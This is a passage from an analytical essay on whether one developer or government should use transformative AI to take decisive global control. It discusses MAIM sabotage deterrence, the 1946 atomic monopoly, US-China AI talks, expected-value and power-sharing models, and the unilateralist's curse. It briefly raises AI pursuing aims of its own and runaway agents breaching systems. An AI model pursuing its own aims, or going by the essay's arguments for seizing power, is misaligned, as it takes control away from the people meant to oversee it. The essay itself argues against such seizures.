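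He would keep China out because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high, but would offer it reassurance. The partnership could share redacted results of its safety tests and eventually accept inspections like those used in nuclear arms control. He says almost nothing about what should happen afterwards, because his subject is the development of AI. He does expect poorer countries to gain benefits through bargaining, and says that what they could bargain with needs further research.

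The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought have considered how the first AGI project could become a world government by default. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen. Someone has to decide what the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word wherever the written rules are unclear. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board could disarm other powers, stop them from building their own systems and claim the resources of space. It might later hand power back, but that would be its own decision.

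If a government in the project could turn authoritarian, more than one government should hold power over it, so that the others can resist. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to either a single country or a global democracy. The United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy, so pressing for one could lead it to go ahead alone. Each member of the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. The shares would be fixed because a country could otherwise take over by growing its population fastest, and after AGI a population might include digital citizens that anyone can copy.

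Two further arguments for limiting membership are less convincing. The first is that moving from one autocrat to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This may be a fair measure of how many moral outlooks are heard, but a coalition that represents 800 million people still excludes 7.2 billion, only a tenth fewer than an autocrat would. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The gap is large, but 31% is still high, and people who approve of strong leaders in a survey have not agreed to give one a superintelligence.

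Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The coalition would govern under an interim arrangement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. This is still deferral, but more careful than the five-year developer's, because a binding agreement would set the date and name who must take part. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and says they are not a verdict on what would be best all things considered.

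### Deterrence by sabotage

Belfield says a rival that cannot win the race has three options: accept American hegemony, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion. Most plans for keeping the lead rely on the rival choosing one of the first two.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the third. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state which sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to stop it, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Since each state knows that the others would do this, none should make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear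 powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff like this already exists. It objects to proposals for an American Manhattan Project because they assume that China would do nothing while its rival prepared to dominate it. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states make clear in advance what would provoke a response, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see enough of their AI work to avoid panic. It also wants states to keep the technology from terrorists and continue competing economically, so MAIM is not a proposal to stop AI development.

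If they are right, the lead is much less useful than its advocates think. A state could stay somewhat ahead, but trying to turn its lead into decisive power would provoke the attack.

Much of the criticism concerns how well states can observe a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not know how close a rival is. They can count large data centres from satellites, but satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. A state might attack a harmless project, or notice a dangerous one too late. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information. They argued that large projects employ thousands of people and leak, and that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades.

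The reply is reasonable up to a point, but the nuclear case was easier because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research progresses gradually. A state that waits for proof of a decisive lead may no longer be able to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a related conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he looked for limits that states could recognise earlier and enforce.

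MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what each side threatens. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, so it only has to act if it is attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and it has to believe that the other side will accept the loss. Sabotage also only delays a project. A country whose cluster fails can build another that is better hidden and better defended, and its rival then has to attack again, which eventually amounts to war.

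The plans for a dominant lead still have a problem, because a frightened state may try sabotage even if sabotage fails as a stable system. If a plan needs rivals to hold back during the most dangerous year of the transition (the period when AI overtakes people in the abilities that power depends on), it has to give them a reason to.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That monopoly is the closest any state or alliance has come to the position these proposals describe.

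The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to use its monopoly on the atomic bomb while it lasted. He thought that if several hostile powers had the bomb, they would sooner or later destroy civilisation with it. He believed that only a world authority with a monopoly of serious weapons could prevent this, and that the Soviet Union would not join one freely. In *Humanity's Last Chance* (1945), he proposed that the United States and its friends form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought a war to compel it would be justified.

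He hoped the threat would be enough, and scholars still disagree about how far he favoured actually fighting. In the 1950s he denied having advocated war, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview and accepted that you cannot make such a threat unless you are ready to have your bluff called. His argument has nearly the same premises as the case for unilateral control: the benefit would be enormous, cooperation cannot achieve it, and the chance to act will soon pass.

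More than seventy-five years later, several hostile powers have the bomb and no nuclear war has happened. That does not prove that the risk was small, since there were some very close calls and nobody could look back on the period if the world had destroyed itself. But Russell was far too confident that the alternative to force was catastrophe, and the people now making similar judgements, who are about as clever and well-meaning as he was, could be making the same mistake.

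The United States proposed international control instead. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

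The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first and setting up controls later. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its programme while America still had the weapons. Even after America had disposed of them, American scientists would have known how to build more. The Soviets also expected to lose most votes in the new authority. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

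Stalin might have rejected a better offer too. He had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, and his spies were already inside the American one. But Aschenbrenner's offer would create the same disagreement about the order of steps. The stronger side wants guarantees before it gives up its advantage, and the weaker side fears that, once it has given them, the stronger side will never do so.

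America's nuclear monopoly also gave it less power than one might expect. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though only the United States had the bomb.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that make the comparison unreliable. An AI lead might widen by itself, because AI could help its owner design better AI, whereas a bomb does not help design the next bomb. A superintelligence could also do far more than destroy cities, so the holder of such a lead might be able to compel everyone else, which America could not do in 1946. Theft would also bring a thief closer to a working system. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets bomb designs, but they still needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who steals the weights of a finished AI model, the numbers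 that determine its behaviour, needs only the hardware to run it.

Controlling materials should be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. But AI might pursue aims of its own, a danger nobody in 1946 had to fear from the bomb. An authority for AI would therefore have to guard against the machines its members had built as well as against the members themselves.

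### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Later that month they agreed to continue it and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese side calls it the "AI Dialogue".

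An incident channel between the US and China would help with one weakness of deterrence by sabotage. After the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a government might easily mistake a runaway agent for a hostile operation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by such an agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

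Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an understanding about all major operations would be an advance.

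The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in control of military AI is thin so far. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi makes a vaguer call for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also does not limit who builds superintelligence or how fast.

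The United States is trying to stay ahead in AI. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American approach is roughly the first half of Amodei's 2024 strategy, without the offer to share the benefits.

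Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whose mandate

If China did give way and the United States took control of transformative AI under a law passed by a large majority in Congress, the voters of a country with about 4% of the world's population would have authorised it. Including the countries on Belfield's list of allies would raise the share to about one in seven. India, a democracy with more people than all of them together, is not on the list, which suggests that chips and military ties matter for inclusion at least as much as elections.

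Neither Americans nor their allies can consent on behalf of Kenyans or Brazilians. The usual defence is that states often affect foreigners without asking them, and sometimes rightly. A country under attack, for example, may bomb the attacker's airfields without the consent of the people who live there. That argument would justify stopping a specific project that was about to kill people, but not supervising every other country's research for decades or deciding who gets the wealth that AI produces.

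Democracy at home may even make the problem worse for outsiders. An elected government answers to its own citizens, so the better its democracy works, the more reliably it will favour them when their interests conflict with those of foreigners. A coalition reduces this bias among its members but not against everyone else.

Forethought replies that most beings who matter morally are not yet born, so neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent them. That is true, but a coalition could still consult living people outside it, such as Kenyans, even though it cannot consult the unborn. Whether good enough results could make up for not consulting them depends on what gives anyone a right to rule.

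Even at home, a state's mandate to lead may be weaker than it looks. Belfield recounts that the US government funded the Manhattan Project through an account it hid from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, less than four months before he used the bomb. If a national AI project were equally secret, the country's voters could not have agreed to it, and they might learn of it only when they could no longer stop it by voting.

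## Weighing the promised benefits

Yudkowsky's lone developer and Aschenbrenner's government project both rest on a bet that taking control, with all its risks, is worth more than leaving power shared. To compare the two options, let near-term extinction be worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach be worth 1. Acting is then worth

s·v + (1 − s)·f

where s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, v is the value of the future under the successful actor, and f is the value of the future after a failed attempt. Refraining is worth

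q·d

where q is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the attempt, and d is the value of a future in which power stays shared.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses gambles to define the values between 0 and 1. On his approach, a future is worth half as much as a near-best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction.

### Acting and refraining

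Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an attempt has a 60% chance of success, a future under the actor's control is worth 0.5, and a future after a failed attempt is worth 0.1. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the world has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the attempt, and a future with shared power is worth 0.7, refraining is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, slightly more than acting. But if the attempt has a 65% chance of success, acting is worth 0.36, slightly more than refraining.

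The two options tie at a success rate of 62.5%. Nobody has attempted such an operation or built the system it would use, so nobody can estimate its odds to within a few percentage points. A realistic estimate might range from 40% to 80%, which puts the value of acting between 0.26 and 0.42. The other inputs are no more certain, and lowering d from 0.7 to 0.67 would also reverse the first conclusion.

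An estimate that narrowly favours acting is weak evidence that acting is better, because the unilateralist's curse means the group that acts is likely to be one whose estimate was too high. Acting on an uncertain best guess, as someone who maximises expected value might propose, would be reasonable if the groups that act were as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. Waiting also usually leaves a group free to change its mind, whereas it cannot undo an attack on its rivals. But waiting can be irreversible too, since the group may lose its lead or the catastrophe may arrive, so it helps most when better evidence is likely to come before the opportunity closes.

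The inputs also affect one another. If Critch is right that planning to act makes rivals race harder, the plan lowers q, and directors who then cite a low q as their reason for acting have partly caused it.

For some inputs, the chance of success hardly matters. As long as failure is worse than success, acting is worth at most v, so if q·d is greater than v, acting would be a mistake even if success were certain. With v at 0.5 and d at 0.7, this is the case when the world has more than about a 71% chance of avoiding catastrophe by itself. If that chance is only 10%, refraining is worth 0.07, and an attempt with a one in five chance of success would be better even if failure were worth nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI among the main arguments against working to prevent such concentration. People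 who disagree about taking control may disagree only about how dangerous the alternative is.

MacAskill puts the danger much lower, using illustrative figures that he says are close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that the future would then be about 10% as good as it could be. Multiplying the two gives 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise this to 0.10, but so would improving the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%. On these figures, an actor who removed every risk of catastrophe but made the surviving future more than a fifth less valuable would have made things worse.

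A would-be ruler might find the same figures encouraging, because a future worth only 10% leaves someone with better values plenty of room to improve it.

### Astronomical stakes

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) describes a possible benefit far larger than any in ordinary politics. With very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay forgoes a great deal of good. Bostrom still concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should focus on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible.

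Delay would lose a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Suppose that the resources of space would last a billion years and produce value evenly throughout. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping Bostrom's phrase for the loss from delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction. The loss from delay gives little support to taking control of AI to bring abundance sooner, though the loss from extinction may support taking control to prevent extinction.

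The promised benefits can also outweigh everything else. If the future could contain 10^30 lives (an invented figure), reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10^21 lives in expectation. On this reckoning, a war that killed a billion people would be a trivial loss, a trillion times smaller than the gain, and a broken promise or an overthrown constitution would not count at all.

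But the size of the future multiplies both sides of the comparison. With 10^30 lives at stake, refraining is better by an expected 10^28 lives in the first example above, and acting is better by the same amount if the chance of success is 65%. Astronomical stakes make the wrong choice far worse, but they don't determine which choice is wrong. They outweigh only the considerations that don't grow with the future, such as the deaths and rights violations the attempt would cause. An actor who dismisses those considerations still has to show that acting improves the odds.

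No evidence distinguishes a plan that lowers the risk of extinction by a very small amount, such as one in a billion, from a plan that raises it by the same amount. If a claim to lower the risk by so little could outweigh a billion deaths, two fanatics with opposite plans could both justify a war.

People also disagree about whether value grows in proportion to the number of lives. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good a future can be, so a future that is already very good gains little from becoming a thousand times larger. Extinction still matters on this view, but the size of the far future alone no longer outweighs every other consideration.

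Finally, taking a risk can be wrong even when its expected value is higher. MacAskill notes that someone can hope for a risky outcome for that reason and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. He says he is not arguing for abandoning common sense when abstract arguments recommend something that seems harmful. A defender can fairly answer that people have never had to apply common sense to extinction, and that a rule against imposing risks must have exceptions if the alternative is bad enough. But the defender then needs strong evidence of the danger, and the number of possible future lives is not such evidence.

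### The value of a small share of power

The values v and d depend on how much good people can do with a small share of the world's power. Suppose that one person in ten would use power well and the rest would produce nothing of value. If everyone shares power equally, a tenth of it is used well. If a single ruler drawn at random holds all of it, there is a one-in-ten chance that all of it is used well and a nine-in-ten chance that none is. On average, the same share of power is used well in both cases, but with a single ruler the result depends on chance.

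If the value of the future is the square root of the share in good hands, shared power that puts a tenth in good hands yields √0.1, or about 0.32. A ruler with a one in ten chance of being good has an expected value of 0.1, because a good ruler yields 1 and a bad one yields 0. Shared power is therefore more than three times as good, and a ruler would need about a 32% chance of being good to match it.

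The square root is a concave function, so each extra share of power adds less value than the last. Under a linear function, value is proportional to the share in good hands, and both arrangements are worth 0.1. Under a convex function, each extra share adds more than the last, and the ruler is worth more than shared power. If value is the square of the share, for example, shared power is worth only 0.01, while the ruler is still worth 0.1.

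A concave function makes sense if a minority can bargain for most of what it wants, and a convex one if good people achieve little until they are in charge, perhaps because a hostile majority bans whatever they try to build. So the case for sharing power depends partly on institutions. The same tenth of the population could be worth 0.32 if they let it trade and 0.01 if they let the majority suppress it.

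Under the square-root function, sharing power among a small group achieves much of the benefit of sharing it with everyone. Ten people drawn at random, each with a tenth of the power, would yield about 0.25 on average, which is more than two thirds of the way from the value for one ruler to the value for everyone. But a company's directors are not drawn at random, and if they all hold the same views, the result is closer to that of one ruler.

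### Whether a ruler would find the good anyway

The gamble would matter less if almost anyone with enough time and a superintelligent adviser would recognize what is best and pursue it. One ruler might then do about as well as eight billion people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this view is probably wrong, though it reports that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts believed something like it.

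A ruler might not want open-ended advice. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a ruler could use an AI the same way. A ruler might also see the person they would become after a million years of reflection as an alien whose opinions they have no reason to follow.

Wealth may not make the ruler generous either, because some selfish wants have no natural limit. A ruler could want more galaxies, more shrines, or more copies of themselves living in bliss. This weakens the hopeful argument that someone a billion times richer than today's rich would have little left to spend money on except other people. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Bostrom and colleagues are right that a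 little generosity from such a ruler could make everyone comfortable, but universal comfort may be a small part of what the future could be worth.

The third argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't act on them. If there are none, people have little reason to reach the same moral conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

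These arguments assume that most of the possible value lies in a narrow range of futures, so small moral disagreements lead to large losses of value. Someone who thinks any free, rich and peaceful world would be nearly as good as possible needs much less from a ruler. They could reasonably worry more about cruelty than about errors in the theory of pleasure.

Forethought argues that you should act mainly as if people's values can converge, even though it may seem that you should seek power yourself if nobody else will share your values after reflection. Suppose that you hold a billionth of the world's power and manage to increase it a hundredfold. If values never converge, the future would then be worth about a millionth of what it would be worth if you held all the power. If they do converge, you could probably do more good by slightly improving humanity's chances of surviving or flourishing.

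This is good advice for most people, but it does not settle the question for the five-year developer, because Forethought makes an exception for people who can enormously multiply their power. The developer's directors could go from a tiny share of power to nearly all of it, so they need a different reason to hold back. One is that the argument for seizing power shows, at most, that the future would be good by the directors' own standards, and everyone else who reasons the same way has grounds to stop them.

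### Moral trade and threats

Forethought puts more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values exchange things so that each thinks the world has improved. Suppose most people want a happy human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies, while a small group wants as many flourishing beings as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the rest, both get nearly everything they wanted, even though one group may be far larger.

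Trade can also work within a single place. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI might make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them with little effort and making them binding.

The method works less well for people who always want more resources and have specific ideas about how to use them. For example, two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other, and either might get a better deal from environmentalists.

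A single ruler may have nobody to trade with. A small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the best values, and people without power have nothing to offer in exchange. Sharing power is not enough, however, because a majority could still ban something that it mildly dislikes and a minority values enormously, when a market or a negotiated settlement would have accommodated both groups.

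Threats are the main danger of shared power. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. Refusing risks an outcome those people would consider terrible, while giving in takes away their means to do good. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could steadily lose resources.

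Forethought thinks that if carrying out threats uses up even a small but meaningful share of the future's resources, trade is likely to produce a mostly great future (one worth at least half of the best feasible future) only on fairly forgiving moral views. These views set a limit on how good the future can be, weigh goods and bads together, and don't count bads much more heavily than goods. If goods and bads are instead tallied separately, with a similar limit on each, both totals may reach their limits and cancel out. If there is no limit on how good the future can be, success is uncertain at best. Preventing threats would make the outlook much better on all the views that set such a limit.

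A single ruler would face no rivals able to make threats, which is a real advantage. But the ruler could still do the harm that rivals might have threatened. Sharing power under a legal order that banned such threats would be better than either a single ruler or shared power without the ban, though Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept such an order or that it would last.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

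Shared power can also produce things that no individual would pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the end of poverty in distant countries, though each would rather the others paid for it.

Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, and nobody cares about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

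A second example adds ordinary needs. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the money they spend on their own basic needs and comforts, y is what they spend on private projects such as simulations, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend and 10 billion people.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
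|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost all of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

For a person acting alone, a dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 and a dollar spent on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if 10 billion people each agree to match that dollar, it adds 0.05, more than it would add if spent on private projects. With these numbers, agreement becomes worthwhile only when about 5 billion people take part. The ruler never faces this choice, because there is nobody to match the dollar.

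The switch from nothing to $99 trillion is so abrupt because the example assumes that private projects never become less satisfying. *Moral public goods are a big deal* also considers people who might always spend the same fraction of their wealth on moral causes, however much good each dollar does, as most donors seem to do today. In that case, neither sharing power nor coordinating would change the total spent on moral causes.

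A ruler might even do better if private wants run out completely. Suppose everyone wants $10,000 for themselves before they care about anything else. Ten billion people would use up the whole $100 trillion on themselves, while a ruler would keep $10,000 and spend the rest on the shared good. This is the best case for a benevolent autocrat, but it requires a ruler whose private wants run out and who then cares about the right things. Billionaires' record of giving gives little reason to expect the first condition to hold.

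Coordination is difficult too, since everybody gains by letting others pay for shared goods. Governments solve this through taxes, and Forethought thinks the best arrangement would combine widely shared power with a government that can tax for causes voters choose. It is less confident that voluntary contracts would work, even with superintelligent help, because people might alter their own minds to stop valuing a shared good and so avoid paying for it.

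A more speculative route, evidential cooperation in large worlds, would work even for a world dictator. It is the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar minds in unreachable parts of the universe will choose. A dictator who accepted it might fund widely valued goods, expecting countless others to do the same. But this is a weak safeguard because it requires the dictator to hold an unusual theory of rational choice.

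People may also agree on the wrong things. They could jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or prefer agreements that benefit a smaller group over ones that benefit everyone. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values national benefits a hundred times as much as benefits for everyone. With a billion compatriots in a world of 10 billion people, the nationalist gets ten times as much from a national agreement as from a global one.

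### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders would be about 10,000 to 1,000,000, if they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do.

The main model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to devote most of their resources to promoting those values. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" mostly care about what happens nearby and will trade away distant galaxies for little in return. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals in power.

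If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single random ruler has an expected value of 0.0001. The expected value is about 0.01 with 100 random powerholders and about 0.43 with 10,000. It then levels off at 0.5, because larger groups contain more rivals as well as more bodhisattvas.

Nobody knows how rare such people are. Forethought multiplies rough guesses for three requirements: a strong enough commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50% of people), the right way of reflecting (10% to 50% of those), and the right starting intuitions (1% to 100% of those). The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Given this uncertainty, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same expected value until there are about a million.

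The benefit from moral public goods also levels off at about a million people, based on a guess that people value a shared good between a millionth as much and just as much as their favourite private good. Better reflection requires fewer people. Having between ten and a hundred rulers instead of one gives the powerful some equals who will argue with them, and adding more, up to about 10,000, may make it more likely that someone will argue for rare but important moral ideas.

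The main drawback of a larger group is that it is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin the future for everyone. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. If a single destroyer could reduce the value of the future to zero, enlarging the group would help only up to about 10,000 people. But Forethought gives this model less weight because it thinks one person is unlikely to be able to do this, since the other powerholders would probably see the danger and demand safeguards.

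The calculation multiplies guesses by other guesses and assumes that the correct moral view values resources linearly. It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of many ways of getting it, and the possibility that the people who get it are worse than average. Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than the one the models produce. The estimate is more useful for comparing arrangements than for choosing a number, and it most clearly implies that a takeover by a handful of people is much worse than a gradual concentration of wealth among millions.

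It is less clear who counts as a powerholder. If every American voter counts, a national project already has far more than a million powerholders, and the models give little reason to include other countries. If only the president and a few dozen officials can direct the AI, the project has almost as few as the five-year developer. The president would also have chosen those officials, so they would differ from one another much less than the model assumes.

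## The judgement and character of those who would take control

The directors of the five-year developer would select themselves as rulers, by concluding that somebody should stop the other projects and then stopping them. People who reach that conclusion are more likely than others to have overrated the plan, and people who act on it are more likely to want power for its own sake.

### The unilateralist's curse

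People with good intentions can still overrate a plan. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. They assume that every member cares only about the common good and estimates the step's value separately, with some error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to take it. The group therefore acts too often, even though no member is biased.

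Suppose that forcibly stopping all rival AI projects is worth −1, and that five well-meaning developers could do it. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer will think the act good only if its error is greater than 1. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(1) ≈ 0.16

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each developer therefore has an 84% chance of judging correctly, but the chance that all five do is only 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

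P = 1 − F(1)⁵ ≈ 0.58

One developer would make this mistake about one time in six. With five developers, each just as careful, at least one would make it more often than not, and with ten the chance is 82%. The average of their estimates would be a fairly good guide, but what happens depends on the highest one. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

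The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he did harm. But he acted because he believed a dangerous rival was close, and the five-year developer's directors believe the same.

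### What a well-meaning developer could do about it

The obvious remedy is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This works if they disagree because they know different things, but less well if they have secrets to protect. Discussion also cannot resolve every disagreement.

A developer that cannot talk to the others can still correct its own estimate by asking what the act is worth, assuming that everyone else has judged it more harshly. A sensible bidder in an auction similarly offers less than an item seems to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be if the true value also follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two potential actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

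This caution does surprisingly little to prevent good acts. If four developers follow the rule, the chance that one of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%. If the act is worth +1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 94%. However, to follow the rule, developers need to know roughly how many others could act and how large their own errors tend to be, and real developers would have to guess both.

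The developers could instead keep their opinions and let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote is better, because in the example with five developers, the chance that three or more misjudge the act is only about 3%. Existing laws can also settle who decides, but national laws don't solve the problem between countries, since the country that rates the act most highly is the most likely to allow it.

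Limiting a vote to those who could carry out the act may skew the result. Some people will be unable to carry it out only because they thought it dangerous and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier AI companies would leave out everyone who decided against starting one because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility that everyone affected should have a vote, even if only three actors could carry out the act.

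The curse does not apply in every case. If the act really is good, having several potential actors helps, because one timid developer cannot prevent it. The curse also needs more than one developer who will be able to act, though they can gain that ability at different times. Finally, the developers' errors have to be at least partly independent. If all five companies trust the same mistaken forecast, they will be wrong together, and neither discussion nor voting will help much.

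Other pressures sometimes already prevent too many good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. A defender of pivotal acts could say that law and fear of retaliation hold AI companies back in the same way. But Ellsberg gave the public information and let it decide what to do, whereas an AI company that carried out a pivotal act would decide for everyone.

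The same arithmetic applies to cooperation that requires unanimous agreement. If a good treaty needs all five parties to agree, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 58% chance of failing. Anyone who prefers a joint arrangement to a lone developer therefore has a reason not to give every participant a veto.

### Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power

The curse arises even among people with perfect motives, but Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people cannot trust their own motives where power is concerned. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, written fourteen years before *AGI Ruin*, he suggested that our ancestors often overthrew corrupt leaders, sincerely believing they were morally better, then used their new power for themselves and left more descendants as a result. If so, evolution tends to make us believe that everyone would benefit if we were in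 charge. An honest person can be wrong about this because the belief feels like an observation about the world.

He compares this to a computer running on corrupted hardware, whose output is poor evidence however convincing it looks. Suppose seizing power would help everyone in 1 of every 100 cases in which somebody considers it. Suppose also that people recognise 90% of the good cases but mistake 30% of the bad cases for good ones. Out of 1,000 cases, they will be rightly convinced in 9 and wrongly convinced in 297, so someone who is convinced has only about a 3% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever good cases are rare and false belief is common.

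Yudkowsky's remedy is the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." He makes no exception for seizures that would really help, because everyone who wants power thinks theirs would. He still judges the rule by its consequences, arguing that, given how human brains work, people do better by following it than by deciding case by case, even if it occasionally makes them pass up a real benefit.

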